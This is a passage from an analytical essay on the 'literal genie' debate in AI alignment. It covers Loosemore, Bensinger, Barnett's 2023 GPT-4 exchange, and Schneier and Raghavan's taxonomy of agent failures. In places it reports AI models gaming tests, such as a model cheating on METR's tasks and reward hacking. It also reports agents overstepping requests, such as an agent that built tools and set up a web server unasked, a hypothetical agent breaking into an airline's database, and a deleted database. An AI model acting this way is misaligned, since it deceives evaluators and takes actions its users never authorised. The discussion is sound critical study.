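Many critics think these stories contradict themselves. In 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky's scenario in which a machine trained to value human smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He objected that the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

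The psychologist Steven Pinker objected similarly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context is part of intelligence, so nobody could build a brilliant machine and forget to include it. In a later chapter on Wiener, he classed the warning about a machine like a "djinnee" with Old Testament prophecies of catastrophe. In an email exchange that Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the two also discussed whether intelligence brings as much power as these scenarios assume. The exchange began with Hanania's article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. If those returns diminish quickly, a machine with a bad goal would be easier to stop, whether or not it understood the request.

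Loosemore (2014) developed the objection in more detail in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is a machine that has the goal of maximising human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. According to Loosemore, such scenarios assume a machine that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and chooses whatever scores highest against those goals. They also require the machine never to doubt its conclusions, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

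But a very capable machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. Loosemore argued that if its programmers protested about the drip, it should treat their protest as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. He even expected such a machine to notice the contradiction in its design and repair it.

His alternative was a system of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single goal statement could ruin such a system, because context would affect every decision. He pointed out that nobody had built a logical machine with human-level general ability, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all systems of the other kind.

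This is a fair warning against confident predictions about a type of machine that doesn't exist. But the example of seven billion people is less reassuring than Loosemore suggests, because people often understand what somebody wants and do something else. The railwaymen who worked to rule in 1972, for example, understood the purpose of their rule book but applied it literally.

One of Loosemore's disagreements with Yudkowsky involves the difference between a constraint and a goal. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the machine's plans against what its programmers intended. He warned that if the machine had to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, it might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with the programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. Each has a point about a different design. A machine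 told to maximise satisfaction can raise it by any means, while a rule to ask first would exclude the rewiring, just as Weld and Etzioni's constraints excluded deleting files without a copy. Someone would still have to define what counts as asking, since a machine could describe a plan in a way that hides the objectionable part.

### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, answered the charge of contradiction in 2013. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant, but denied that this would make it do what they meant. He argued that its programmers have to write its goals at the start, when neither they nor the machine fully understands human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes him as writing that this imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis" of what the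 machine does, even after it has become intelligent enough to understand those values better.

Bensinger argued that an instruction to adopt better goals once the machine understands them would also have to be in the code, and that there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what the programmers meant by it.

So the machine does not misread the request. Its failure resembles that of the office assistant who moved the papers onto the chair. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett also quotes gives a biological comparison. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this has not made them object to contraceptives. The comparison shows that a creature can understand the process that made it without adopting that process's "purpose". It tells us less about machines, because natural selection has no intentions to explain and cannot inspect the result before releasing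 it.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2019) complained that Pinker had not engaged with this reply. He said Pinker raised an objection at a public event minutes after Häggström had answered it by explaining the difference between a machine's final goals and its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as means to the final ones. Intelligence helps a machine choose means, but Häggström's side denies that it corrects the final goal.

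Bensinger's distinction is sound, but whether it defeats Loosemore's argument depends on the form of the goal. If the nanny's goal is a fixed measurement, such as the level of dopamine in people's brains, the programmers' protest gives it no reason to stop, because they are not disputing the measurement. If its goal is to make people happy in the ordinary sense of the word, it has to work out what "happy" means, and loud protests from the people on the drip are excellent evidence that it has the meaning wrong. Loosemore's argument works in the second case, provided the nanny's builders have found a way to make her pursue the ordinary meaning of a word. Nobody had found one in 2013, but language models later seemed to do something like pursuing ordinary meaning, which reopened the dispute.

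### The 2023 exchange about GPT-4

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the discussion site LessWrong that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. GPT-4 usually did what users intended and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Barnett separated three problems.

| Problem | Did Barnett think MIRI had expected it to be hard? | What he thought GPT-4 had shown |
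|---|---|---|
| Getting a very advanced AI to understand human values | No | Nothing that MIRI had denied |
| Getting a usable judgement of how good any outcome is | Yes | It is easier than MIRI had suggested |
| Getting an AI to pursue what that judgement favours | Yes | It remains unsolved |

His argument depended on the middle row. A machine that understood human values could still be no help, because it might lie or stay silent. But anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, he argued, and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. As evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called the story of the sorcerer's apprentice "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty Soares named was that the broom's objective left out other things the apprentice cared about.

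Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of wishes matters because builders have to get all of it into the machine's preferences, and shaping preferences is much harder than producing accurate predictions. Barnett replied that he had never said Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to have that trouble.

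Another participant suggested that the two might really disagree about how hard it is to put human values into a machine. If those values are complicated, it is hard to do by luck. But if GPT-4 can already judge outcomes, a programmer needs only a very short instruction, in effect "call GPT and ask it what's good". A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Defenders of the idea replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

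The telephone comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the whole problem is solved, but Barnett didn't think that. It also doesn't show that the middle problem is as hard as it was. In the era of Cyc, nobody could have written a program that answered moral questions about as well as a random stranger.

Barnett was also right that some expectations had failed. He quotes Bensinger, who admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If machines had learned to understand English only shortly before they could control Earth's destiny, people would have had no time to use that understanding to make them safe.

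One pessimist in the thread argued that deep learning, the method behind language models, was very bad news because its results are so opaque, and that having language models at the centre of AI was only slightly good news. Another participant accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but wanted that care to survive much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that nobody could talk out of its restrictions, without filtering its inputs or outputs. This test is more useful than arguing about old essays because developers could try it.

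### Later versions of both sides

In a note added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay's central example was not an AI and that its point was the complexity of human values, not what AIs could understand. One later reviewer of Barnett's post called it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI, and another insisted on reading it as one regardless of what Yudkowsky says now.

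A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his conclusion. Around 2015, he wrote, people on LessWrong commonly imagined that someone would give a general AI a specific goal, perhaps as a mathematical function, and that the AI would follow it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models instead usually carried out instructions as the user meant them.

This has held up fairly well as a description of ordinary use. It is less accurate for models under test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated on METR's tasks, though its cheating does not look like taking orders too literally either.

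The pessimists' case has changed too. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives a machine a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour during training but lead to catastrophe in a more powerful machine or in unfamiliar situations. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the concern has real force but worries less than they do, especially about systems of intermediate ability.

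This argument no longer depends on the machine being literal. The Outcome Pump delivered exactly what the man had specified, but a machine with strange drives might never pursue the stated goal, so a perfectly worded wish would not help. Old stories about command interpreters and expert systems therefore give the argument very little support, and the absence of literal genies is little evidence against it. Critics who respond to the 2025 book by pointing out that chatbots understand requests are addressing the older argument.

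In July 2026 Schneier and Raghavan applied the genie comparison to ordinary AI agents, distinguishing two ways an agent might betray a request. It can misinterpret what the user wants, like the god who granted Midas his golden touch, and buy a coffee plantation for someone who asked for a cup. Or it can deliver the right result but cause harm along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a sold-out flight. Their examples of harm are mostly hypothetical, but they report that the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools and set up a web server, none of which he had asked for, before it found the bug and solved his problem.

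They judge an agent by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, and they make no claim about superintelligence. This is a better standard than asking whether the agent was "literal". An agent that breaks into a database and one that buys a plantation both fail it, even if the causes are entirely different.

### People who supply the context

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, drew on the same history in their 2006 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. They described machines as literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people as sensitive to context and having a stake in what happens. They called this "Norbert's contrast" after Norbert Wiener. Because a machine acts on its model of a situation and cannot reliably detect when the model no longer fits, they argued that designers should treat the person and the machine as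 one system, and make it easy for the person to see what the machine is doing and redirect it.

The Cali crash supports this recommendation. The pilots needed to know that the computer had turned the aircraft towards Bogotá, and a better display or a spoken warning might have alerted them in time. The recommendation would be worth following whether superintelligence arrives in five years or never, because the case for it assumes only that machines sometimes act on an incorrect representation of the situation.

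The contrast makes people sound better at this than they are, though. The Cali pilots had a stake in the outcome and still missed the turn. Michigan's investigators applied the same averaged wages as the computer, and more than a quarter of the people Opper asked about the car wash chose to walk. People can supply context only if they have the facts, the time and the authority to act on them. The contrast is also less sharp for language models, which supply a great deal of context themselves. When the models get it wrong, though, the companies that run them and the people affected still bear the consequences.

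Believers in superintelligence would add that people can work jointly with a machine only if they can follow what it is doing, and they expect a very capable machine to act too fast or too cleverly for that. Woods and Hollnagel's advice doesn't answer this worry, but it applies to nearly every machine in the historical record.

### What old cases can support

Even if every story about a literal machine were true, the number of stories would not show how often machines fail in this way. It depends on three quantities:

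stories = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people retell

Suppose a command interpreter runs a billion commands, one in a million does harm because the machine took it literally, and people retell 2% of those cases. That produces 20 stories. An experimental program that runs 200 times, fails on one run in ten and has every failure retold also produces 20. The experimental program is 100,000 times as likely to fail on a given run, but a collector of anecdotes would find the two equally dangerous. (All these figures are invented.)

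Nobody has counted all the uses of these machines, including the times a shell deleted exactly the files its user wanted gone. Schneier and Raghavan point out that even for current AI systems there is no agreed measure of how genie-like they are. They propose building one from tasks that tempt an agent to take unreasonable shortcuts, with scores based on its worst behaviour and weighted by harm. This could be a good way to compare agents, but it would not give a failure rate for everyday use either, for the same reason that McCarthy's cholera test could not.

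Retelling also affects which failures people remember and how they describe them. A machine that did "exactly what it was told" makes a neater story than one with a faulty beacon or a badly imported file. Mariner 1, Robodebt and Replit's deleted database have all been included in the collection, though none is a clear case of literal execution. The collection therefore probably exaggerates the share of computer failures that come from taking instructions literally. It may still understate the number of such failures, since many go unrecorded or unreported.

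One well-documented case is enough to prove that machines can fail by taking instructions literally, and there are several. But anyone who argues from these cases that a far more capable machine would probably fail the same way also needs a reason to think that the old and new machines are alike in the relevant way.

The failures of rule-based systems only weakly resemble those of language models. MYCIN's cholera advice came from missing knowledge, while language models more often fail to use knowledge they have. Cases from the 1970s can't show how often language models will fail this way, or whether such failures become rarer as models improve.

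Programs that keep whatever raises a score, such as EURISKO and the boat-racing program, resemble language models much more closely than programs that follow commands or rules do. Developers still train language models partly by rewarding high scores, so the same mismatch between score and purpose can arise. These two cases are better evidence about future machines than the far more numerous stories about commands and rules, although the damage in each was limited to a research program or a game.
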